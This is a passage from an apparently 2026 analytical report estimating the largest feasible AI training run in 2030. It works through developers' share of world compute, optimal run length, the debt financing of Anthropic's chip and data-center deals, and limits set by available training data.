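A developer can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only while other users have a share to lose. Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers that together hold 20% of the world's computing power. Their total grows 4x a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's grows 3x. Their share then rises by a third each year:

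share after 5 years = 20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84%

They pass 80% shortly before the end of the fifth year, and about nine months later they would have every AI chip in the world. Before then, either their growth slows to the world's rate or chip production speeds up.

Five years may be too long. The world's capacity grew 2.6x in the latest year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If that growth continued, the two developers would reach 80% in a little over three years. Given the outlook for chip production in the previous section, it is hard to see how they could keep quadrupling their capacity even through 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 2.9 million H100e between them at the end of 2025, and quadrupling every year would take them to about 190 million at the end of 2028. By then chipmakers will have sold only 160 million to 230 million in total.

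Epoch AI calculates that continued growth of 4x a year after the room for growth runs out would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It doesn't expect progress to stop if that proves impossible, since even flat spending adds chips each year. But the largest training runs have grown about as fast as OpenAI's stock of chips, and their growth would probably slow if the stock grew more slowly.

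One developer's share in 2030 will depend on how many strong competitors it has. If two developers split 80% equally, each has 40%, and if five do, each has 16%. The previous section's assumption of a one-fifth share looks reasonable, though perhaps slightly low for the leader.

### Users, experiments and final runs

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion, about a quarter of the total, on inference (serving users). In 2025 the split was roughly even. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research that year, or 60% of its cloud bill, according to Epoch AI.

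The share of chips used to serve users may keep rising. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10x a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could serve was growing only 3x to 4x. But more revenue from users also pays for more chips, so training runs won't necessarily get smaller in absolute terms.

Most R&D computing goes to work other than the final run, which produces the released model. Developers also generate artificial training data, train many smaller models to test ideas first, and train some models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D spending before going public.

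| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from its video models, and without them it falls to about 12%. The shares also measure spending, and final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP because experiments leave chips idle more often. Even so, three companies of very different sizes all spent most of their R&D computing on work other than final runs.

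While it lasts, a large run takes a bigger share of a developer's capacity than a yearly average suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the start of that year and 390,000 at the end, so it probably had around 200,000 midway through the run. GPT-4.5 would then have used between a fifth and a half of all OpenAI's chips, or between a quarter and two-thirds of those not serving users. OpenAI's cloud spending suggests it had somewhat more chips, which would make these shares smaller.

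One run can probably use at most about half of a developer's chips. Josh You told Transformer that a run of 1e27 FLOP in 2025 would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and called that "pretty irresponsible." By one estimate, OpenAI was using 44% of its computing to serve users, so the run would have left almost nothing for experiments.

### The chips in one place

A run on one campus can use only the chips installed there. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 40% of its computing power at New Carlisle. The largest site that OpenAI could use, Fairwater Atlanta, had about 370,000 H100e, equal to 21% of OpenAI's total, but OpenAI shared it with Microsoft. Google spreads its chips more widely. Its largest site in Epoch AI's data, in New Albany, Ohio, had about 210,000 H100e, equal to 13% of what DeepMind was using.

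Epoch AI cautions that a campus may also contain more chips than its developer can use as one cluster, even where a network connects all the servers. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000.

The next table applies these cuts to a run in 2030. It assumes that half of the developer's chips serve users, as at OpenAI in 2025, and that the run uses between a quarter and two-thirds of the rest, as GPT-4.5 did. The campus has 7 GW of total power in the low case and 10 GW in the high case.

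| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide by the end of 2029 | 260 million H100e | 470 million H100e |
| One developer's fifth | 52 million | 94 million |
| Not serving users | 26 million | 47 million |
| Available for the run | 6.5 million | 31 million |
| Most that the campus can power | 17 million | 24 million |
| Largest 200-day run on the campus | 9e28 FLOP | 3e29 FLOP |

The developer's other work limits the run in the low case, and the campus limits it in the high case. A run of 2e29 FLOP falls within the range. The weakest assumption is the share of R&D chips that goes to the run, because it rests on one uncertain example. A developer that expected the run to produce a much better model could raise that share by suspending more of its experiments for a few months.

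### The best length for a run

A longer run uses more total FLOP without needing more chips. But a developer that starts early has to use older chips and methods. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out how early to start a run that must end on a fixed date, T.

Suppose that progress in hardware and algorithms increases the effective compute that a given budget buys at a continuous rate g. Effective compute here means FLOP adjusted for how well the algorithms use them. If the run starts at time S and keeps the chips and methods it began with, its total effective compute is proportional to

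F = e^(gS) × (T − S)

Waiting raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g(T − S) = 1, so the best length is

T − S = 1/g

Starting a run of L days one day later, with the same end date, shortens it by a fraction 1/L but increases the computing power on each remaining day by a fraction g. If L is greater than 1/g, the gain from waiting is larger than the loss.

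To convert yearly growth factors into continuous rates, take their natural logarithms. The rates can then be added. If hardware improves 1.4x a year and algorithms 3x:

g = ln 1.4 + ln 3 ≈ 1.435

1/g ≈ 0.70 years, or 8.4 months

Epoch AI, which uses 1.35x for hardware, estimates 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that uncertainty comes from the rate of algorithmic improvement, which could be between 2x and 6x a year.

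Growing budgets make the best run length even shorter, because a developer that waits can also afford more chips. The table adds budget growth of 2.8x a year, the rate Sevilla and colleagues used for spending on training.

| What improves while the developer waits | Best length |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 36 months |
| Hardware and algorithms | 8.4 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 4.9 months |
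| The same, but the developer can add new chips during the run | 6.5 months |

The last row uses an extension of the model from May 2026. In this extension, the developer buys more chips as new money arrives, which removes much of the reason to wait for a bigger budget. The developer still cannot change the algorithms after the run starts.

A run that misses the best length of 8.4 months by a month or two loses little effective compute. With hardware and algorithms improving at these rates, a 200-day run gets 97% of the effective compute of an 8.4-month run, and a 100-day run gets 72%. The model sets no upper limit on raw FLOP. A year-long run on the same budget would perform more operations than an 8.4-month run, but its older algorithms would more than cancel the gain.

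### How long runs have lasted

The training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 models. On that trend, runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

The trend implies a training run of about four months for a model released in February 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 3, and one of seven and a half months for a model released now. The later figure may be too high, because few recent run lengths are public and competition gives developers a strong reason to finish sooner.

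*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a LessWrong post that grew out of a 2023 mentorship program with Epoch AI, tested the 1/g model against 95 past runs. None lasted longer than six months, which is consistent with most versions of the model. But the chips were on average 2.5 years out of date, so developers evidently weren't timing their runs to get the best hardware. Chips improve in jumps every year or two, and most runs are too short for a delay to bring better ones. The model also assumes the chips are worthless once the run ends, though the developer can use them for other work.

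These are good objections to the model as a description of how developers decide, but weaker objections to using it as an upper limit. The post's author still considered that limit plausible, and extrapolating from the data gave a similar soft limit of about six months for runs before 2030. In a later comment on the post, a member of Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the drawbacks of a late release, but still expected a limit of around a year.

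OpenAI faced that choice with GPT-5. According to Transformer, the company could have waited another year in the hope of a much larger model but was under intense pressure to release something better by the summer of 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* also cites market pressure. A developer in the middle of a long run risks losing customers to competitors that release sooner.

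Developers can't shorten the largest runs by waiting until just before a deadline and briefly renting an enormous number of chips. A customer would do this if it could rent any number of chips for any period, but no cloud company keeps millions of them free for occasional use. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts.

A 200-day run looks like a sensible central assumption for 2030. It would be slightly longer than any of the 95 runs in the 2023 data, and close to the best length when the developer can add chips during the run. A 300-day run would be possible, but its developer would have to expect little competition or unusually slow progress in algorithms.

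### Failures, restarts and continued training

More chips also mean more frequent failures. If each chip failed on average once in five years, a run on 20 million chips would lose one about every eight seconds. The software would have to replace failed chips automatically while the others kept working. Sevilla and colleagues note that when Meta trained its OPT language model on 128 servers, it couldn't keep the run going for more than a day or two at a time, because staff had to find and fix many of the faults by hand.

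Mistakes in the code may force a developer to throw away a half-finished run, so they can be much more expensive than hardware failures. The possible loss grows with the length of the run, which is another reason to keep runs short.

Developers can avoid some of this risk by training one model in stages. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* pointed out that training can resume from a saved copy on new hardware, and even with improved learning methods. OpenAI seems to have built its early reasoning models, such as o1, by further training GPT-4o and its smaller version. Epoch AI assumed that this extra training took 1% to 30% as much computation as training the original models.

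If developers could apply every new algorithm to an existing model, they would have no reason to wait for better algorithms, and the best run length would move toward the 36 months in the table's first row. But some improvements require a different model architecture, and the developer then usually has to start again. The commenter thought runs were short partly because researchers had not yet settled on the best architectures.

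Training in stages also lets a developer release a model after each stage, so total training compute can keep growing for more than a year without delaying a product. Two 200-day stages on the same campus would give the final model about twice the FLOP of one stage. But the final model would keep an architecture chosen more than a year before its release.

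## Paying for 100-billion-dollar training clusters

A 5 GW cluster costs $250 billion at Jensen Huang's lower figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. If the equipment lasts five years, a six-month run uses a tenth of its working life, so the run's share of the cost is about $25 billion. Electricity adds roughly $1 billion. Renting 5 GW for six months would cost a similar amount, $25 billion to $33 billion, at annual prices of $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt.

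No developer can buy just that tenth. Someone has to pay for the chips and buildings before the run starts, and a cloud company that pays for them wants a customer who will commit for years. The developer must either raise the $250 billion itself or sign a lease long enough for another company to borrow against. Either way, the developer needs other uses for the cluster during the remaining four and a half years.

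Much of that work is serving users. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving customers. (An S-1 is the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the public.) The remaining $13.9 billion was enough to cover the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. The cluster can also run experiments and later training runs, and chips too old for the largest run can still serve a finished model.

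Borrowing adds interest. If a lender puts up the whole $250 billion and the developer repays it in equal yearly amounts over n years at interest rate r, then:

yearly payment = $250 billion × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

| Interest rate | Years to repay | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| 5.75% | 5 | $59 billion |
| 8.5% | 5 | $63 billion |
| 12% | 5 | $69 billion |
| 5.75% | 6 | $50 billion |
| 5.75% | 3 | $93 billion |

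Doubling the interest rate raises the payment by less than a fifth, while cutting the repayment period from five years to three raises it by more than half. How long the chips stay useful therefore matters more than the interest rate. The table overstates the payments because the buildings outlast the chips, but only slightly, since chips and other computing gear make up around 80% of a data center's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

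### The loan for Anthropic's chips

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly the whole sum. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) traces how they did it.

The largest part is $34.5 billion of debt for more than 1 GW of tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs with the chipmaker Broadcom. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several banks. The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction. It buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt, and the racks serve as collateral.

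Because one separate company holds the lease, the racks and the debt, the lenders know exactly what they have a claim on, and Broadcom knows the most it could owe. The lenders also release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it. They are due to release around $24 billion by summer 2027.

| Layer of debt | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
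|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasuries | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom then pays the A1 and A2 lenders what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Investors in the B layer get whatever is left. They paid 98 or 99 cents for each dollar of debt, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*, so their return is a little above 8.5%.

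The guarantee accounts for at most the 2.75-point gap in interest rates between A2 and B, since A2 investors are also repaid first. On $24 billion, that gap comes to $660 million a year at the start. Anthropic could probably have afforded the extra interest. The guarantee probably mattered more for how much Anthropic could borrow, because it opened the deal to investors who would not have lent $30 billion without it to a company with so short a record.

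### The loans for the buildings

Five project companies have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centers for the chips. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the data centers and supply them to Anthropic.

| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
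| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |

The average is $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Borrowing for chips adds at most $34.5 billion, which brings the debt to no more than about $45 billion per gigawatt, not counting the developers' own money. Huang sells chips and might have had reason to choose a convenient number, but these loans suggest $50 billion is about right.

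At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack has a ten-year lease and starts paying rent as each building opens. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment toward the debt. In exchange for this support, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. The support begins only when the lease does, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf's promise to pay for finishing the buildings. They are charging 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 investors are. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

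The building lease is also twice as long as the chip lease, so from the sixth year someone will have to fill Lake Mariner with new chips or keep finding uses for the old ones.

### Larger deals since August

In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley agreed to provide $63 billion to supply Anthropic with more of Broadcom's chips and networking gear, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. A new special-purpose company will buy the equipment and lease it out, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom is supporting the senior debt, about $43.5 billion. The remaining 31% of the financing ranks below that debt and appears to have no such support. That share was 13% in the first deal, so investors now seem willing to take more of the risk directly.

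Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic itself up to $42 billion (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). That is about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to a five-year lease of TPUs. At the first deal's price, the full commitment would buy about 3.6 GW of chips. One developer has therefore committed to leasing equipment on nearly the scale of a 5 GW cluster, though Anthropic may well spread it over many sites.

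The lease is part of a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners provide the land, power and buildings and Anthropic pays for the chips. Google and Amazon could together contribute another $35 billion of financing, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

### What developers and cloud companies owe

Figures for Anthropic's total commitments range from $475 billion, which covers only cloud computing, to about $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Tully counts $630 billion and calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion of it. Anthropic's customers have committed to far less, and in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can leave with little or no notice.

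Its current finances are strong all the same. Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Tully expected its share sale to raise another $100 billion. The second quarter brought in $11.6 billion of revenue against $5.6 billion of computing costs, or $2.08 for each dollar. (The first-half figures from Kahn imply higher computing costs than this, so they probably include other infrastructure.)

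OpenAI was in a weaker position early in 2026. It planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year, nearly twice its annualized revenue, which had passed $25 billion by February. A developer whose computing bill is that much larger than its revenue relies on investors to pay much of it. OpenAI's revenue has presumably grown since then.

Most of the commitments Forlini describes are for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027. Only $125 billion to $150 billion is for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031, so Anthropic has yet to find most of the money for a cluster that could host the largest training run of 2030.

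The finances of the companies that own most of the computing are also strained. In May 2026, spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI found that month that capital expenditure (capex) took most of the operating profit of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Their capex has been growing about 70% a year. If it started at 80% of profit and kept growing at that rate while profit grew 20% a year, it would exceed profit in about eight months. Operating cash flow is larger than profit because depreciation lowers profit without using cash. But unless profits grew much faster, the extra cash would postpone the shortfall by only a year or so.

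Hyperscalers are therefore borrowing. Their AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). These figures imply that such companies sell about $3.8 trillion of bonds a year, so a 5 GW cluster paid for entirely with bonds would account for 6% to 7% of annual sales.

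The Bank of England also estimated that the hyperscalers could owe slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt. Much of it will fall due over many years, and some of the guarantees may never cost anything.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warned that AI financing was becoming more complex, circular and opaque, which makes trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread. Anthropic's deals are an example of this circularity. Broadcom supplies the chips, guarantees the loans that pay for them and may lend the customer money for the lease. Google helps design the chips, supports the rent on the buildings, owns part of Anthropic and competes with it.

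### Whether money is already the limit

Epoch AI argued in August that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth at the leading developers. Lenders assembled much of the $50 billion in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, and some accepted the B layer with no guarantee. Investors who would lend that much to a company with $9 billion of annualized revenue should lend far more to one with $47 billion, a level Anthropic had passed by May. Each deal also produces contracts and prices that lenders can reuse in the next one and, if all goes well, a record of payments. Epoch AI expected later deals to be larger, and the $63 billion deal in October fits that prediction.

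The case rests heavily on Broadcom and Google, which is a weakness. Only $4.5 billion of the $50 billion (9%) had no support from either. Broadcom (2026) says that its platform with Apollo and Blackstone should enable more than 20 GW of computing through 2028. At the first deal's prices, the chips would cost about $690 billion, and guarantees on the same scale would expose Broadcom to about $580 billion of losses. That is two and a half times the $230 billion of AI chip revenue Broadcom projects for fiscal 2028.

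Broadcom's exposure could already reach nearly $115 billion, counting the first guarantee, the senior debt in the October deal and the loan to Anthropic. That total assumes that Broadcom stands behind all of the senior debt and Anthropic borrows the full amount. The credit rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but has warned that the risk would rise if Broadcom did several such deals in a short time.

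Either other companies will have to offer guarantees or investors will have to accept more unguaranteed debt. Both are starting to happen. In August, Nvidia announced a plan with six large financial firms to mobilize more than $500 billion for the AI industry, according to 李 in *博通联手黑石筹资600亿美元，为Anthropic等AI公司铺路算力*.

*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, paid partner content in The Information, argues the opposite. It draws on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. McKinsey projects that demand for data centers could reach 156 GW by 2030, which would cost almost $7 trillion to meet. Charles Fisher, Lambda's chief financial officer, said that lenders hesitate because chips depreciate over about six years, while the cable networks he used to finance last for decades. Lenders also worry that the industry has too few customers.

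These difficulties are real for a smaller cloud company, but the panel's own remarks undercut the headline. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said that markets will always finance a project whose customer has a good credit rating, and Fisher said the problem was partly timing. Nebius solved it by getting Meta to promise to buy any computing that Nebius could not sell to others. Money may be scarce for most of the industry but still available to the few developers that might attempt the largest run, so for them Epoch AI looks right about the next year or two.

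### What could make money run short

If a 5 GW cluster cost $59 billion a year and made up 40% of a developer's computing, the share of Anthropic's computing that was at New Carlisle, the developer's whole computing bill would be about $150 billion a year. At $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of computing, its annual revenue would be about $310 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to $67 billion a year, so its revenue would need to grow about 1.5x a year to reach $310 billion by mid-2030. Growth of about 1.25x a year would cover the computing bill but no other expenses.

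Anthropic is growing much faster than that, but its growth is slowing. Its revenue rose about 150% from the first quarter to the second and 45% from the second to the third. Its adjusted operating margin was 10% in the first half and, according to Mowshowitz, 11% in the third quarter, so a price war could quickly eliminate that profit. Lenders would also have to commit to the cluster in 2028 or 2029, before they knew whether the revenue would come in.

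The resale value of chips matters most if a developer stops repaying its loan. After two years of equal payments on a five-year loan at 5.75%, the developer still owes 63% of the amount borrowed. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so by then new chips would provide the same computing for 59% of the original price, and a buyer would pay less than that for used ones. In a normal market, selling the racks would probably not repay the whole debt.

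The chip market has been unusually strong in 2026. Rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of the year, and Robbins says that even Nvidia's V100 and A100, which are several generations old, still earn good returns. But a developer would be most likely to default after demand for AI had fallen, when used chips would be hard to sell and Broadcom's own sales would be weak. Google's support is more dependable in such a slump because the company has large businesses outside AI.

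Higher interest rates would do less direct damage, as the payment table shows. But they could lower share prices, which would make it harder for developers to raise money by selling stock. The Bank of England found that borrowing costs had risen worldwide and that share prices still looked stretched on some measures, even after recent falls.

The size of the economy sets a more distant limit. AI capex of $1 trillion a year is almost 1% of world output and equal to 3% of US GDP. One $250 billion cluster built over three years would take about 8% of that spending, so the economy can easily afford it. Buying all the chips that factories might produce would be harder to afford. If chip sales grow 1.5x to 2x a year, the industry will have to pay for 43 to 100 GW of them in 2029. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $2.2 trillion to $5 trillion, and capex would have to grow 1.3x to 1.7x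 a year from 2026. To reach $5 trillion, capex would have to grow at the hyperscalers' recent pace for three more years, and AI spending would equal nearly 5% of today's world output.

Investors might refuse to invest that much unless AI had begun to speed up economic growth. If they limited their investment to 2% of world output, the industry could still afford about 40 GW of new computing in 2029. A developer with a fifth of that would get 8 GW, more than enough to fill a 5 GW cluster.

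## Whether training data runs out first

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens. The largest training set that any developer disclosed in 2025 or 2026 has 40 trillion. To express a stock of data as a ceiling in FLOP, let r be the number of tokens per parameter, so that N = D/r and C = 6ND becomes:

C = 6D² / r

Training compute grows with the square of the number of training tokens, so losing half the usable text cuts the largest run to a quarter. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, holds about 500 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a run of 7.5e28 FLOP, less than half of what a large campus could power in 2030, so a developer training only on text would run out of data before power.

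### How much text exists

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the size of the web from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. They took the average amount of plain text per page from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most open training sets:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes / 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The updated estimate for 2024, which accounts for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that uncertainty comes from the size of the index, which could hold 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. Common Crawl has only about 130 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of 5e27 FLOP.

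The stock of training data grows slowly. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear almost as fast as new ones appear. Epoch AI assumes the stock will grow 7% a year, or 50% by 2030, which would raise the ceiling on training compute to 1.7e29 FLOP.

Private text is more plentiful. Social media platforms together hold around a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), and messaging apps hold about as many. But training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy, and no single company has all of them. Paying people to write is hardly practical either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

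### What filtering and access rules remove

Developers discard most of the text they collect. They delete duplicates, then use software to score the remaining pages and drop the worst. FineWeb's developers threw away about 85% of the tokens in building that public dataset. In another experiment, researchers got their best results from the top 10% of the raw data, and adding the rest seemed to help no more than repeating the top 10%. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on.

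Epoch AI's ceiling of 7.5e28 FLOP already includes this loss. Epoch AI assumes that a developer keeps a fifth of the text and trains on it five times, so the two adjustments cancel. The table shows them separately and assumes 20 tokens per parameter.

| Share of the web kept | Unique text | One pass | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 trillion tokens | 8e26 FLOP | 2e28 FLOP |
| 20% | 100 trillion | 3e27 | 8e28 |
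| 40% | 200 trillion | 1.2e28 | 3e29 |

If the largest run made a single pass over 100 trillion tokens, it would be only about three times the size of GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a separate summary of the Villalobos estimates, puts the stock after both adjustments at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That stock would allow a run of 2.7e28 FLOP, and the interval corresponds to a range of 3e27 to 3e29.

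Developers also can't use everything a search engine can find. Site owners can block the programs that collect training data or require a login, and copyright holders can sue. If such restrictions removed 30% of the usable text, the ceiling would fall by half.

Epoch AI argued in 2024 that copyright was unlikely to reduce the volume of data much, even if courts decided that training on published text is not fair use. Individual writers would struggle to prove that a model had trained on their work, and large publishers could sell licenses, as The Atlantic, Time and Vox Media had done with OpenAI. That seems right for volume, but the owners of books and newspapers are the most able to enforce their rights, and quality filters are most likely to keep text from those sources. Copyright could therefore remove a much larger share of the good text than of text overall.

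### What a repeated token is worth

Repetition does more than anything else to raise the text ceiling, so its value matters a great deal. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure it. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They fitted a formula for how much fresh data a repeated dataset is worth:

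D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Training on a dataset four times is worth about as much as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh data. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16 times as much.

Later work is less favorable to repeating data. The formula implies that extra passes never hurt, but models can start to memorize their training data and get worse at predicting new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that this damage grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its data. With 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, a model of 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes clearly beat one of 700 million parameters trained for ten.

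The newest measurements, in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), show that a second pass is worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh data. At up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones after four or five passes. At that rate, five passes over 100 trillion tokens would be worth about 300 trillion fresh tokens, compared with 450 trillion under Muennighoff's formula. The run could still perform 7.5e28 FLOP, but about 40% of that work would be wasted.

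Chai and Xiong also found that, for a fixed amount of text, the best combination of model size and passes keeps improving with more compute until about five or six passes, after which any larger run makes the model worse. In their fits for 500 million and 1 billion unique tokens, this limit was roughly 10 × U² FLOP, where U is the number of unique tokens. If the relationship held for 100 trillion tokens, the limit would be 1e29 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure. But that is 100,000 times more text than in their larger fit, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

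Both limits apply to ordinary training methods, which researchers developed when fresh text was plentiful. One remedy is stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero, which discourages memorization. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it tenfold cut the damage from repetition by about 70%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model trained on 200 million tokens could get if compute were unlimited. Under the standard approach, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With weight decay up to 30 times the usual level, performance kept improving as models got bigger. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that combining these methods matched the best result of the standard approach with 5.17 times less data.

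If that gain carried over to the largest runs, it would raise the ceiling about 27-fold (5.17²), on top of the gain from repetition, which the standard approach already used. But the full gain is a projection from tiny experiments to unlimited model size. It is reasonable to expect some of it by 2030, since developers have a strong reason to look for such methods and would probably not publish them.

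Data is therefore a softer limit than power. A developer that runs short of text can still do a larger run by repeating the text more times or enlarging the model, but each FLOP improves the model less.

### Images, video and audio

Epoch AI counts about 10 trillion images on the internet and about 10 trillion seconds of video. The video figure comes mostly from YouTube, which has around 14 billion videos averaging ten minutes each. To add these to the stock of text, it converts them to tokens. Some models use 1,024 tokens per image, but the most efficient encoders need only 32, drawn from a smaller vocabulary than text uses. After adjusting for the vocabulary, Epoch AI takes 22 text tokens as its central guess for an image or a second of video:

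20 trillion × 22 = 440 trillion tokens

Audio adds perhaps 50 trillion to 100 trillion more tokens. Epoch AI says that images and video might each contribute as much as text, which would allow training runs ten times larger. But by its own central estimates, images and video together add slightly less than the 500 trillion tokens of text, which would allow runs about 3.5 times larger.

Epoch AI's final range for 2030 is 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens, or 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. The next table shows why the range is so wide by starting from central values and changing one assumption at a time to the high value in Epoch AI's illustration. All the calculations keep 20% of the data and use the text growth rate for images and video too.

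| Assumption | Central | High | Ceiling with only this one high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 500 trillion tokens | 2,000 trillion | 4e30 FLOP |
| Images and seconds of video | 20 trillion | 40 trillion | 1.3e30 |
| Tokens for each | 22 | 100 | 4e30 |
| Growth by 2030 | 1.5x | 2x | 1.1e30 |
| Passes over the data | 5 | 10 | 2.4e30 |
| All of the above | | | 1.7e32 |

With every assumption at its central value, the ceiling is 6e29 FLOP. The top of the range is hard to believe because it requires counting ten passes over the data as ten times as much data, which the repetition experiments contradict. It also requires counting the extra tokens from a less efficient image encoder as more data. Training on an image encoded as 100 tokens instead of 22 uses more compute, but the image contains no more information.

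A bigger doubt is whether pictures can replace text at all. Developers already train on images, mainly so that models can understand them, and images have made up 10% to 40% of the data for models with that ability. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) finds that training on text and images together improves a model's abilities with both, but it favors a fairly low proportion of images. There is little evidence that training on trillions of seconds of video would make a model better at law or programming. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* says the expansion depends on such data bringing comparable gains in useful abilities.

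### The largest disclosed training sets

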